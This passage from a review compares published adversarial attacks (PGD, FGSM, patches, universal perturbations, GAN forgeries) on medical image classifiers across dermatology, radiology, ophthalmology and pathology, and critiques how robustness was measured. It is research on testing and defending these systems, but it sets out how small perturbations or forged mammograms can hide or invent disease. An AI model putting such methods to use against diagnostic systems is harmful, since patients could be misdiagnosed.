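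*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, some perturbations fool both of two classifiers that give the same answer on nearly all images from a common source. The result could cover two melanoma classifiers, but its premise fails between specialties. For example, a melanoma classifier and a pneumonia classifier have no common set of images on which to agree.

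We can infer little about how severe a perturbation's effect will be from the fact that it transfers. A pattern might reduce a skin model's accuracy to 10% and an X-ray model's only to 60%, and that would still be clear transfer. Transfer can also depend on direction. Katzir and Elovici cite earlier experiments in which the success rate changed when the surrogate and the target swapped roles, so testing transfer from skin to X-ray doesn't establish how well attacks transfer from X-ray to skin.

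Similar severity implies recurrence only when combined with other information. Two models that both keep 95% accuracy under attack are similarly robust, but the attack has failed on both. Two models with a robust accuracy of 15% are similarly weak, but if one of them scored 15% before the attack, the attack did not lower its accuracy. If the attack sharply lowered the skin model's accuracy, and the other model was accurate on both unaltered and shuffled images, a small difference in robust accuracy means that the attack has recurred.

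A shared cause implies recurrence if the cause is present in both specialties and is enough by itself to produce the weakness. It does not imply transfer or similar severity. For example, small training sets might leave both a skin classifier and a retina classifier dependent on brittle features, but the skin classifier could depend on colour variations and the retina classifier on the edges of blood vessels. A defence that removed the shared cause should help both models. However, a defence that helps both does not necessarily mean they share a cause, since it may work against two different weaknesses. Smoothing an image, for example, could remove a perturbation regardless of why the network was sensitive to it.

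### An attack that needs ten times the budget on slides

An attack might reduce skin, X-ray and retina classifiers to zero accuracy with a budget of 1 grey level, but need 10 grey levels to do the same to a slide classifier. Recurrence would then hold for slides if a change of 10 levels leaves the tissue's appearance intact. If the changes must also escape notice, recurrence is doubtful, because Bortsova and colleagues could see perturbations on lymph-node patches once the budget rose above about 2.6 levels.

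Whether severity is similar depends on the budget. The slide classifier is far more robust at 1 grey level, but all four classifiers score zero at 10 levels and are probably unharmed at a hundredth of a level. For this reason, *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed plotting robustness over a range of budgets. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that rankings of classifiers at a single budget can be heavily biased by the budget chosen, and that suitable budgets depend on the data.

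Medical results show such a reversal. Bortsova and colleagues ran FGSM with surrogates trained on the same images as their targets. With a budget of 0.01 on intensities from −1 to 1, the AUC was 0.61 for chest X-rays and 0.70 for lymph-node patches. With a budget of 0.06, it was 0.52 for X-rays and 0.33 for patches. The X-ray classifiers therefore looked weaker than the patch classifiers at the small budget but stronger at the large one.

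A perturbation budget that is larger on one measure can be smaller on another. Hirano and colleagues limited universal perturbations to a percentage of the images' average L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values). A 4% perturbation changed over 80% of an Inception v3 network's diagnoses on chest X-rays, whereas it took 6% to change about 70% on OCT scans. But OCT scans are mostly dark, and their average norm was 15,077, compared with 40,738 for the X-rays. The 6% OCT perturbation therefore had a norm of about 905, and the 4% X-ray perturbation about 1,630. Both sets were greyscale images resized to the same dimensions, so the OCT perturbation was little more than half as large.

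### A pattern that still works when shuffled

Suppose that a pattern computed on a skin model makes 30% of an X-ray classifier's correct diagnoses wrong, and shuffled copies of the pattern make 28% wrong. The X-ray classifier is fragile, but almost any noise of that size would show this, and computing the pattern on the skin model added almost nothing. In the notation above, S − N is 2 points, so perturbation transfer fails for any sensible margin.

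Results can also fall between the extremes. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) used chest X-rays to train a network that generates perturbations, then applied them to everyday photographs with a budget of 10 grey levels. The perturbations changed 40.8% of the labels from the classifier VGG-19, while random noise changed 23.6%. For ResNet-50 the figures were 22.0% and 18.1%, so noise accounted for most of the apparent success. On fundus photographs, Bortsova and colleagues' FGSM perturbations with a budget of 0.06 lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.33, and noise alone explains about a quarter of that fall. At 0.02 they lowered it to 0.44, while shuffled copies left it at 0.85, so the smaller budget better separates the effect of the attack from that of noise.

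Shuffling is a limited control because it breaks smooth blotches into fine grain, and a network may react to blotches of any kind. A random pattern with the same smoothness would show whether the details learned from the skin model matter.

### One network for all four specialties

If one network classifies skin images, X-rays, pathology slides and retinal images, then fₛ, fᵣ, fₚ and fₒ are the same function. S(fₛ → fᵣ, ε) therefore equals S(fᵣ → fᵣ, ε), and perturbation transfer between models cannot be distinguished from recurrence. This leaves open whether a fixed pattern computed from skin images also works on X-rays.

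Most experiments change the model and the images together. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, changed only the images. They computed universal perturbations from 100,000 everyday photographs, using the medical classifier they meant to attack. With a size limit of 4%, the perturbations changed about 80% of a skin classifier's diagnoses and about 50% of a chest X-ray classifier's. This is strong evidence that an attacker doesn't need medical images, but it isn't perturbation transfer, because the attacker had the target's weights.

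*Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) describes attacks on a single image encoder shared by chest X-rays, fundus photographs and dermoscopic images. An encoder is the part of a system that converts an image into internal features. Each image received its own perturbation, so success on all three kinds would count as recurrence across image types. The shared encoder would be an obvious candidate for a common cause, but it might have learned different brittle features from each kind of image.

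### Accuracy at a new hospital

Machine-learning researchers usually say that a model "generalises" if it stays accurate on images it wasn't trained on. In medicine, the demanding version of this test uses images from another hospital, with different scanners, cameras and patients. The model and the diagnostic task stay the same, and there is no attacker. The test compares R(f, 0) on images from the old and new hospitals, whereas the five claims concern attacks or defences and compare specialties.

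As with rotations and colour changes in skin images, a classifier can have one weakness without the other. It could score 90% at both hospitals and 0% under attack, or lose accuracy on a new scanner's darker images but resist attacks. Accuracy at different hospitals is therefore not evidence for or against recurrence.

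## The same attacks on skin, chest X-ray and retinal classifiers

The most direct way to test whether a weakness recurs across specialties is to run the same attack on classifiers from each. Finlayson and colleagues did this in 2018 for skin lesions, chest X-rays and fundus photographs. In 2019, Ma and colleagues used smaller perturbation budgets and more attacks. Both teams used ResNet-50 for all three image types, so the architecture can't explain differences between their results.

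### PGD on three ResNet-50 classifiers

Finlayson and colleagues built three binary classifiers. The first separated melanomas from benign moles. The second separated chest X-rays showing pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses, from X-rays labelled "no finding". The third detected diabetic retinopathy of grade 2 or worse, the point at which a patient needs a referral. All three performed reasonably well on unaltered images, with AUCs close to those of the well-known systems they were modelled on.

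PGD ran for 20 steps with a budget of 0.02 and pushed each image towards the wrong diagnosis. The black-box attacks used a separately trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives accuracy followed by AUC and includes the patch attacks discussed below.

| Attack | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0%, 0.910 | 94.9%, 0.937 | 87.6%, 0.858 |
| PGD, white-box | 0%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 |
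| PGD, black-box | 0.01%, 0.002 | 15.1%, 0.014 | 37.9%, 0.071 |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5%, 0.828 | 92.1%, 0.539 | 67.5%, 0.482 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9%, 0.000 | 9.7%, 0.004 | 1.37%, 0.000 |

White-box PGD made every diagnosis wrong in all three specialties. The test for recurrence strictly requires repeating the attack with shuffled perturbations, which Finlayson and colleagues did not do. However, noise is unlikely to explain the errors, because shuffled perturbations with a budget of 0.02 barely affected Bortsova and colleagues' retinal classifiers.

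All three classifiers tied at 0%, so that result can't show which is weakest. In the black-box tests, PGD removed almost all of the retinal classifier's accuracy, 84% of the chest classifier's and 57% of the skin classifier's, which makes the skin classifier look the most resistant. However, black-box results depend on how closely the surrogate resembles the target as well as on how fragile the target is. Each specialty had only one surrogate, so a different training run might have changed the figures.

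### How 37.9% accuracy can go with an AUC of 0.071

Two black-box results for skin images seem to contradict each other. The AUC of 0.071 means the classifier ranked a melanoma above a mole in only 7% of pairs, yet it classified 37.9% of the images correctly.

Accuracy depends on whether each score falls on the correct side of a threshold, usually 0.5, whereas AUC depends only on the order of the scores. An attack that lowers the scores of melanomas and raises those of moles reverses the order once the moles score higher than the melanomas, but the classifier still diagnoses a mole correctly until its score crosses the threshold. A made-up example with 2 melanomas and 14 moles shows the effect.

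| Images | Melanoma score after the attack | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 melanoma | 0.01 | Wrong |
| 1 melanoma | 0.03 | Wrong |
| 2 moles | 0.02 | Correct |
| 4 moles | 0.10 | Correct |
| 8 moles | 0.90 | Wrong |

Six of the 16 diagnoses are correct, an accuracy of 37.5%. The melanoma scores higher in only two of the 28 possible pairs of a melanoma and a mole. Those two pairs match the melanoma at 0.03 with each of the two moles at 0.02. The AUC is therefore 2/28, or 0.071. The classifier gives its chosen diagnosis an average probability of 92%, which also matches the average confidence that Finlayson and colleagues report.

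In this example, the classifier misses every melanoma, and all of its remaining accuracy comes from moles. The real scores may have been distributed differently, but the example shows why 37.9% accuracy is weak evidence of resistance. Under black-box PGD, the three specialties are also much closer in AUC than in accuracy, with AUCs of 0.002, 0.014 and 0.071.

### Patches change the order

Finlayson and colleagues also computed adversarial patches with Brown and colleagues' method. As a control, they used ordinary patches made from the medical images to which the classifier had most confidently assigned the desired diagnosis.

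In the black-box test, adversarial patches reduced accuracy to 1.37% for the skin classifier, 3.9% for the retinal classifier and 9.7% for the chest classifier. The skin classifier was the least resistant to patches, although it had been the most resistant to black-box PGD. The retinal classifier did worse than the chest classifier under both attacks.

The ranking changes when the effect of ordinary patches, the control, is subtracted, and the chest classifier becomes the most vulnerable. Ordinary patches lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on skin images, 12.5 on fundus photographs and less than 3 on X-rays. They can do this because a patch can cover a lesion, and a piece of a real melanoma pasted beside a mole is itself a sign of disease. Adversarial patches lowered accuracy by a further 66 points on skin images, 75 on fundus photographs and 82 on X-rays.

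On X-rays, accuracy again understated the damage. Ordinary patches left accuracy at 92.1% but lowered the AUC from 0.937 to 0.539, barely better than chance. Accuracy can stay high in this way when most of the X-rays are healthy.

### Attacks of one grey level or less

Ma and colleagues built the same three yes-or-no tasks from the same public collections. All their attacks were white-box. As well as FGSM and PGD, they used the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps without PGD's random start, and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW). CW narrows the lead of the correct diagnosis over the strongest wrong one, instead of raising the loss used in training. They tried budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255. At 1/255, or at most one grey level, the accuracies were:

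| Attack | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.03% | 93.99% | 87.62% |
| FGSM | 1.15% | 1.90% | 29.98% |
| BIM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.21% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.43% |
| CW | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.21% |

With FGSM alone, skin classifiers would seem far more robust than chest X-ray and retinal classifiers. The iterative attacks closed the gap without a higher limit on perturbation size, so for most of the skin images that withstood FGSM, its single step had missed a harmful perturbation within that limit. These results are stronger evidence than Finlayson and colleagues' that the weakness recurs across specialties, because the perturbations were at most about two-fifths as large. However, rounding to 8 bits could weaken or erase these perturbations.

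The skin figures come from a test set of 533 images, compared with 8,383 X-rays and 10,644 fundus photographs. The percentages match whole numbers of images if Ma and colleagues counted only the 467 skin images that the classifier had diagnosed correctly before the attack. In that case, FGSM left 140 correct, PGD left two, and BIM and CW left one each. With 467 images, chance could shift the 30% result by only about four percentage points either way, so it can't explain the gap between 30% and 2%. The one-image difference between PGD and BIM is too small to be meaningful.

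Ma and colleagues' AUCs require more caution. After PGD the skin classifier's AUC was 0.0074, which matches the average of 1/385 and 1/82, and 385 and 82 add up to 467. This suggests that they computed AUC from yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities, which makes it the average of the accuracies in the two classes. By the same arithmetic, FGSM left 135 of 385 skin images correct in the larger class but only 5 of 82 in the smaller one. If the larger class was benign, as is usual in collections of this kind, FGSM made the classifier miss 94% of the melanomas it had previously found.

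The chest classifier also performed poorly on unaltered X-rays, with an AUC of only 0.61 despite an accuracy of 94%. If this AUC is also an average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy X-rays, and most of the X-rays were healthy, the classifier found only about a quarter of the pneumothorax cases. In that case, nearly all the correct diagnoses that the attack overturned were "healthy" ones. Finlayson and colleagues' chest classifier, with an AUC of 0.937, gives better evidence that an attack can hide a disease the classifier would otherwise detect.

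Ma and colleagues also trained chest classifiers with three and four classes by adding masses and then nodules, which are smaller. At a budget of 0.3/255, accuracy under FGSM fell from 16.26% with two classes to 10.07% with three and 3.01% with four. Under PGD, it fell from 0.56% to 0.30% and 0.08%. They concluded that additional classes make a classifier more vulnerable, which is plausible because an attacker who accepts any wrong answer has more to choose from. However, accuracy under CW was highest with three classes, at 1.84%, and PGD at 1/255 reduced every version's accuracy to zero.

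### Are medical classifiers easier to attack than others?

Ma and colleagues generalized from the small budgets. They write in their abstract that medical classifiers "can be" more vulnerable than classifiers of everyday photographs, but in their conclusion they call attacks on medical images "much easier to craft". They attribute the vulnerability mainly to networks that are too large for simple medical tasks.

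Ma and colleagues' evidence is that their iterative attacks on medical images succeeded more than 99% of the time with a budget of 1/255, whereas attacks on everyday photographs often need more than 8/255. But the figure for photographs comes from an earlier publication and refers to targeted attacks, in which the attacker must make the network give one chosen answer. Their own attacks were untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success. When a network chooses among, for instance, a thousand classes, an untargeted attack is easier than a targeted one. In a two-class medical task the two are equivalent, because there is only one wrong answer.

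Ma and colleagues' results with more classes also weaken the comparison with ImageNet classifiers. If extra classes make untargeted attacks easier, an ImageNet classifier with a thousand classes should be especially easy to attack this way. A fair test would be to train ResNet-50 to separate two everyday categories, using as many images as the medical task has, and run the same untargeted attack on this model and the medical one. Without such a test, the claim that medical classifiers are easier to attack has little support.

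Finlayson and colleagues had made the different claim that medicine may be "uniquely susceptible" to attack. They based it largely on conditions outside the network, such as the money available from fraudulent billing, slow hospital software updates and the standardised way staff take medical images. They didn't attack any classifiers of everyday photographs, so their experiment can't show whether medical networks are unusually fragile.

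### The Luxembourg experiments on chest X-rays

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) disputed earlier results for chest X-rays, arguing that researchers had drawn general conclusions from narrow tests. Of the 16 peer-reviewed publications it reviewed on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers, all used a single collection of X-rays each, nine tested only one architecture, and nine tested only yes-or-no classification. The review incorrectly describes Ma and colleagues' classifiers as less vulnerable with more classes, when the published trend was the opposite.

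An X-ray can show several diseases at once, and radiologists may disagree about them. Ghamizi and colleagues therefore replaced ordinary accuracy with a measure based on rankings. It is the share of the k diseases the classifier rates most likely that are also among the k leading diseases in the correct labels. If an X-ray is labeled "effusion" and "atelectasis" and the classifier's top two are "effusion" and "mass", the score for k = 2 is 50%. The measure is less clear for an X-ray with fewer than k diseases, because all the absent diseases tie at zero in the correct labels.

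They attacked six DenseNet-121 networks, each trained on a different collection of X-rays or combination of collections, using white-box PGD with 25 steps and a budget of 1/255. On X-rays from the collection that Finlayson, Ma and their colleagues had used, the score for k = 1 ranged from 1.62% to 13.78%, depending on the network's training images. The network that scored 13.78% was trained on that same collection. Under the same attack, it scored 34.38% and 3.31% on X-rays from two other collections.

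Ghamizi and colleagues concluded that earlier claims of a 100% attack success rate were far from true and that some classifiers resist attack. Their results support this only weakly, because the scores on attacked X-rays are low and, without the matching scores on unaltered X-rays, it is hard to tell how much the attack lowered them.

There are also signs that the attack was weak. The score for k = 1 rose from 3.84% to 8.06% when the budget grew from 0.5/255 to 4/255, although the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Ghamizi and colleagues called this unexpected and suspected that 25 steps were too few. Perturbations computed on the network trained on combined collections left it with a score of 4.78%, while those computed on the other networks left it with about 2.4%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists this pattern as a warning sign.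 Ghamizi and colleagues also ran a version of PGD that steered each network towards diseases that rarely occur with the correct one, and the score of the network that had kept 13.78% fell to about 3%.

The Luxembourg experiments by Ghamizi and colleagues therefore don't disprove that chest X-ray classifiers share the weaknesses of skin classifiers. They also don't show how X-ray classifiers compare with classifiers of everyday photographs, because they attacked only X-ray classifiers. Their most useful result is the range from 3.31% to 34.38% for one network on three X-ray datasets. This range is wider than the gap between skin and the other two specialties under Ma and colleagues' FGSM attack, although the two studies used different measures.

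### Is any of the three specialties weaker than the others?

A network's architecture can affect its robustness as much as the image dataset does. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* compares six networks on the same skin images under a four-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Their accuracies ranged from 82% to 88% on unaltered images, but from 0% to 52.79% under attack. The most fragile was a network built specifically to find melanomas, and the least fragile was VGG-19, an older general-purpose design.

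ResNet-50 kept 36.15% accuracy in that comparison, but Ma and colleagues' PGD attack had reduced a ResNet-50 to 0.43% on skin images at a quarter of the published budget. Their attack took 20 steps instead of four, which may explain part of the difference. The networks' training and the scaling of the images may also have differed.

The same publication compares specialties, with a different architecture and task for each. PGD reduced accuracy to 0% for the melanoma network and a retinal network, but to 45.5% for a chest X-ray network. The chest network's accuracy is inflated because it gave a separate answer for each of 14 diseases, most of them absent in any one patient. Its advantage over the retinal network nearly disappears when measured by AUC, which was 0.308 for the chest, 0.263 for the retina and 0.000 for skin.

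There is good evidence that classifiers of dermoscopic images, frontal chest X-rays and fundus photographs are all vulnerable to the same attacks. Two teams each computed new PGD attacks for all three image types, and accuracy fell from about 90% to below 0.5% every time, even though the teams' perturbation budgets differed by a factor of at least 2.5. This evidence comes from convolutional networks of 2018 and 2019 and doesn't cover other radiology or ophthalmology images, such as CT or OCT scans.

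The evidence for similar severity is much weaker. If "similar" means a difference in robust accuracy of less than 15 percentage points, the skin and chest classifiers were similar under white-box PGD and black-box patches, but not under FGSM or black-box PGD. The agreement under white-box PGD means little, because nearly every classifier's robust accuracy was zero.

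## Histopathology, CT, MRI and mammography, and benchmarks covering several specialties

Finlayson, Ma and their colleagues did not attack pathology classifiers, and their only radiological images were chest X-rays. Later experiments cover pathology and other kinds of radiological images. Some also test attacks on vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and calculate how each square relates to all the others.

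### Tumour cells in breast tissue

Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, attacked a classifier that looks for tumour cells in breast tissue. The image patches measured 224 by 224 pixels and covered an area of tissue about 56 micrometres across. The 1,157 positive patches each contained at least five tumour cells, and the 878 negative patches contained none. A ResNet-18 (a smaller version of ResNet-50) pre-trained on ImageNet reached 89% accuracy and an AUC of 0.96.

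White-box PGD then reversed every diagnosis, even with a perturbation limit of half a grey level, just enough to survive rounding. When Foote and colleagues instead limited the number of altered pixels, changing 20% of the pixels was enough. They did not repeat the attack with shuffled perturbations, but random noise of half a grey level is unlikely to reverse every diagnosis from such an accurate classifier. The weakness therefore also appears in pathology, at a perturbation limit no larger than the one Ma and colleagues used for skin.

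Foote and colleagues tested whether a pathologist could still recognise tumour in images altered by an attack. They chose 20 tumour patches that the network had diagnosed correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. The pathologist, who didn't know the labels, examined the original and altered patches twice and found tumour in 17 and then 18 of the originals, and in 18 of the altered patches both times. This check is more relevant than asking whether an image looks altered, as Allyn and colleagues did with skin images. However, all 20 patches contained tumour, so the check couldn't show whether a perturbation ever makes healthy tissue look cancerous.

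Foote and colleagues also computed a universal perturbation from the 702 tumour patches in their training set. When they added it to 376 new tumour patches, the network missed the tumour in 319 (84.8%). They computed and tested the perturbation only on tumour patches, so it only had to push every image towards "no tumour". An attacker could use it to hide cancers, but it might not make the network misclassify healthy patches.

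*Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems* (2023) reports a similar collapse in a classifier that separates benign from malignant breast tumours. The classifier's accuracy fell from 98.90% to 10.99%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Kidney and stomach cancers, slide by slide

In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained networks to distinguish three types of kidney cancer (clear cell, chromophobe and papillary) and two types of stomach cancer (intestinal and diffuse). They trained on slides from 897 kidney patients and 191 stomach patients, then tested each task on 249 patients from a different hospital. The tumours were not marked on the slides, so they took 100 random tiles of 512 by 512 pixels from each slide and labelled every tile with the slide's diagnosis.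 They averaged the tile scores to get the final prediction.

The table gives the AUC per patient under white-box PGD.

| Budget | Kidney, ResNet-50 | Kidney, vision transformer | Stomach, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.782 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.380 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.029 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

If intensities ran from 0 to 1, the largest of these budgets allowed a change of only 0.38 of a grey level, which rounding to 8 bits would remove.

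The two ResNet-50 columns also show how much robustness can vary within one specialty. At the smallest budget, the kidney classifier was almost unaffected, while the stomach classifier ranked patients worse than chance. The stomach classifier was less accurate before the attack and was trained on fewer patients, and either might explain the gap. The result of comparing skin with pathology would therefore depend on which of the two tasks represented pathology.

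### How much more a vision transformer withstands

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues describe vision transformers as "orders of magnitude more robust" than convolutional networks. Their results for individual tiles support a smaller advantage. They attacked 450 kidney tiles and included BiT, a convolutional network with more weights and more pre-training than ResNet-50, to check whether size or pre-training explained the transformer's lead. PGD succeeded on the following shares of tiles:

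| Budget | ResNet-50 | BiT | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.44% | 16.22% | 2.22% |
| 0.00075 | 34.67% | 33.78% | 7.33% |
| 0.0015 | 50.22% | 45.56% | 14.44% |
| 0.1 | 64.00% | 63.33% | 60.89% |

BiT was about as fragile as ResNet-50, so size and pre-training alone don't explain why the transformer was more robust. PGD fooled the transformer at a perturbation budget of 0.0015 exactly as often as it fooled ResNet-50 at 0.00025, a roughly sixfold difference. FGSM and AutoAttack give nearly the same ratio. At a budget of 0.1, the transformer's advantage almost disappears.

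Even a budget of 0.1 fooled the networks on only about 60% of tiles, probably because the networks already misclassified many single tiles, which some attacks couldn't count as successes. On each network, AutoAttack stopped at the same success rate as the Square attack, which changes random squares without using gradients: 54.89% for ResNet-50, 58.00% for BiT and 55.78% for the transformer. That would happen if both attacks had overturned every correct answer. If so, AutoAttack at a budget of 0.0015 overturned 89% of ResNet-50's correct answers and 24% of the transformer's.

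Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues play down the results at a perturbation strength of 0.1 because they place it at the threshold of visibility. In their test, a doctor looked at three tiles, each at 50 perturbation strengths, and the estimated thresholds were higher, at 0.19 for ResNet-50 and 0.13 for the transformer. Those thresholds are doubtful because 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 is 33 grey levels, whereas Bortsova and colleagues could see perturbations of lymph-node patches above about 2.6 grey levels.

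Newer transformers also fail under larger perturbations. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked UNI2-h, a vision transformer that serves as a foundation model for pathology. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data, and developers reuse their internal features for many tasks. Wang and colleagues kept UNI2-h's weights fixed and trained a simple classifier on its features to sort patches of colorectal tissue into nine classes, such as tumour, fat and muscle.

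Wang and colleagues lowered the accuracy from 97.37% to 0% with perturbations computed separately for each patch. When they added the same perturbations to other patches, accuracy was 95.00%, so the size of the perturbations alone did little harm. The attack changed pixel values in steps of 0.01, up to 100 times. On the same scale, a single step is more than six times Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' budget of 0.0015. The two results are therefore compatible, because a transformer can resist minute changes and still fail completely under larger ones.

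Wang and colleagues also computed a universal perturbation from 900 patches in about 13 minutes on one graphics card. With a limit of 20 grey levels out of 255, the perturbation lowered accuracy on new patches to 12.27%, close to the 11% expected from random guessing among nine classes. Random noise within the same limit barely affected accuracy. The researchers describe the altered patches as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but also report clear visual changes when they added the perturbation to patches from another collection.

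A program that diagnoses a slide by combining thousands of patches might average away the errors an attack causes on single patches. Wang and colleagues tested this on SlideChat, which answers questions about whole slides. They computed a universal pattern for its image encoder and added it to every patch. Accuracy over all tasks fell from 54.2% to 49.1%, and accuracy at predicting whether a breast tumour carries the oestrogen receptor fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the disruptions "accumulate" across a slide. However, the average loss of five points is much smaller than the losses on single patches, so the attack was weaker on whole slides.

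### Lesions cut from CT, mammograms and MRI

Researchers in cancer imaging ran the same attacks on CT, mammogram and MRI images. For each type, they trained a separate VGG16, an older convolutional network, to classify lesions as cancerous or not. Each image was cropped around a lesion: there were 2,600 lung nodules from CT, 1,696 breast lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI. Half the lesions in each set were cancerous.

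The next table gives the results of white-box PGD with a budget of 0.004, which is one grey level if intensities run from 0 to 1.

| | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% |
| Percentage points lost | 49.8 | 52.5 | 87.2 |
| Share misdiagnosed before the attack | 24.6% | 23.6% | 6.4% |

MRI seems by far the most fragile, with a loss of 87 points, but the accuracy under attack almost equals the share of images that each network had misdiagnosed beforehand. This happens when an attack reverses every answer in a yes-or-no task, because the diagnoses that were wrong become the only correct ones. An attack does this if it pushes each image away from the network's own answer rather than from the true diagnosis.

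If that explanation is right, PGD overturned practically every correct diagnosis in all three image types, and the MRI network lost the most percentage points of accuracy because it started with the most correct diagnoses. The weakness then recurs in CT, mammography and MRI lesions, and any difference in severity would show only at smaller perturbation budgets.

The same researchers concluded that medical classifiers are more vulnerable than others. At the same budget, a network for reading handwritten digits kept 99.0% accuracy, and one for recognising objects in small colour photographs kept 71.9%. Unlike the comparisons by Finlayson, Ma and their colleagues, this one includes attacks on non-medical classifiers. But the digit images are only 28 by 28 pixels and the photographs 32 by 32, and both tasks have ten classes. A larger image gives the attacker more values to change, so image size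 could explain some of the gap unless the researchers shrank the medical images to match.

Full-size mammograms gave a different result. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025), a classifier given ordinary training on mammograms of 1024 by 1024 pixels kept its performance above 50% until the attack budget reached 5. If that means 5 grey levels out of 255, it is about five times the budget that overturned nearly every diagnosis of the cut-out lesions. The paper suggests that high resolution makes attacks harder to compute, but Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that small changes add up implies the opposite. An attack with too few steps would also make the classifier look robust, so a longer attack on the same mammograms would be a useful test.

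White-box attacks on CT programs don't always succeed. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) examines a program that stands in for a human reader when physicists choose scanner settings. The program looks for faint objects in scans of a phantom, a manufactured object that imitates the body. An attack that used optimisation to find perturbations succeeded close to half the time, whether the program had to detect an object or locate one. The weakness therefore recurs in another use of CT, though this program did not diagnose patients.

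Unlike a skin photograph, a CT or MRI scan can show the same lesion in several neighbouring slices. A radiologist sees those slices, but VGG16 receives a flat image. An attacker might have to alter all the slices at once to fool a program that reads the full volume, and the experiments on cut-out lesions don't show whether that is harder.

### Forged mammograms and five radiologists

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, also tried to fool a mammography classifier, but they changed the medical content of the images. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make images that another can't distinguish from real ones. Their GANs added cancerous tissue to healthy mammograms and removed it from diseased ones.

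The classifier had an AUC of 0.82 on genuine mammograms. Of the 363 images it had classified correctly, the forgeries changed the classification of 251 (69.1%). Removing cancer changed it for 42 of 44 images, and inserting cancer changed it for 209 of 319.

When anatomy is forged, the classifier may be right about the new image, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this happened here. When they relabelled each forgery according to what the GAN was meant to show, the classifier's AUC was 0.94, higher than on genuine images. The 69.1% is therefore not comparable with the success rate of an adversarial perturbation, and it is not evidence that the weakness of skin classifiers recurs in mammography.

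Five breast radiologists then judged whether each of 436 mammograms, half of them forged, was real. They were not asked to diagnose the images. Afterwards they studied 100 real mammograms, each beside its forged version and a third image showing the difference, and judged a new set of 440. The table gives the share of each kind of image that they identified correctly.

| Years of experience | Forged, before training | Genuine, before training | Forged, after training | Genuine, after training |
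|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Less than 1 | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

The share of forgeries recognised is misleading by itself, because a reader who called every image forged would score 100%. As in Allyn and colleagues' test with skin images, guessing makes the share of forgeries recognised and the share of genuine images accepted add up to about 100%. Before training, the radiologist with seven years of experience had a total of 165%, and the least experienced had 105%, hardly better than guessing. Training clearly helped only the radiologist with 12 years of experience, whose total rose from 135% to 148%. The radiologist with 13 years recognised more forgeries after training but also rejected more genuine images, so the total barely changed.

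Zhou and colleagues argue that radiologists would catch an ordinary adversarial perturbation more easily than a forgery, because the program's diagnosis would contradict what the image plainly shows. This is a fair point where a radiologist reads every mammogram independently. But if the program's answer decides which mammograms a radiologist reads, the radiologist may never see the altered image.

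### Two benchmarks from April 2026

MedMNIST is a set of small, standardised medical image collections that researchers use for quick comparisons. Its standard images measure 28 by 28 pixels, although larger versions exist. Two publications from April 2026 report attacks on its skin images and on its images from other specialties, but their rankings of skin's vulnerability differ.

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested four convolutional networks and three transformers on three MedMNIST collections (skin lesions, colorectal tissue and retinal images) and on CheXpert (chest X-rays). They used seven attacks at five perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and paired every surrogate with every target within each family of networks, for a total of 3,500 configurations. Their main metric was the attack success rate, the share of images misclassified after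 the perturbation.

For convolutional networks, skin images were the easiest to attack and chest X-rays the hardest. White-box attacks succeeded on 99.5% of skin images and 79.6% of chest X-rays, while black-box attacks succeeded on 95.4% of skin images and 52.8% of chest X-rays. For transformers, white-box attacks succeeded on at least 99.5% of images in each of the four collections, and both white-box and black-box attacks succeeded on 100% of chest X-rays.

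This ranking is unreliable because Curl and colleagues tested networks that had ImageNet weights and no training on medical images. Such networks cannot tell a melanoma from a mole. Random guessing among the seven skin classes would be wrong 86% of the time, and the metric counts all those errors as successful attacks. Curl and colleagues report no accuracy on unaltered images that could separate errors the networks would have made anyway from errors the attacks caused.

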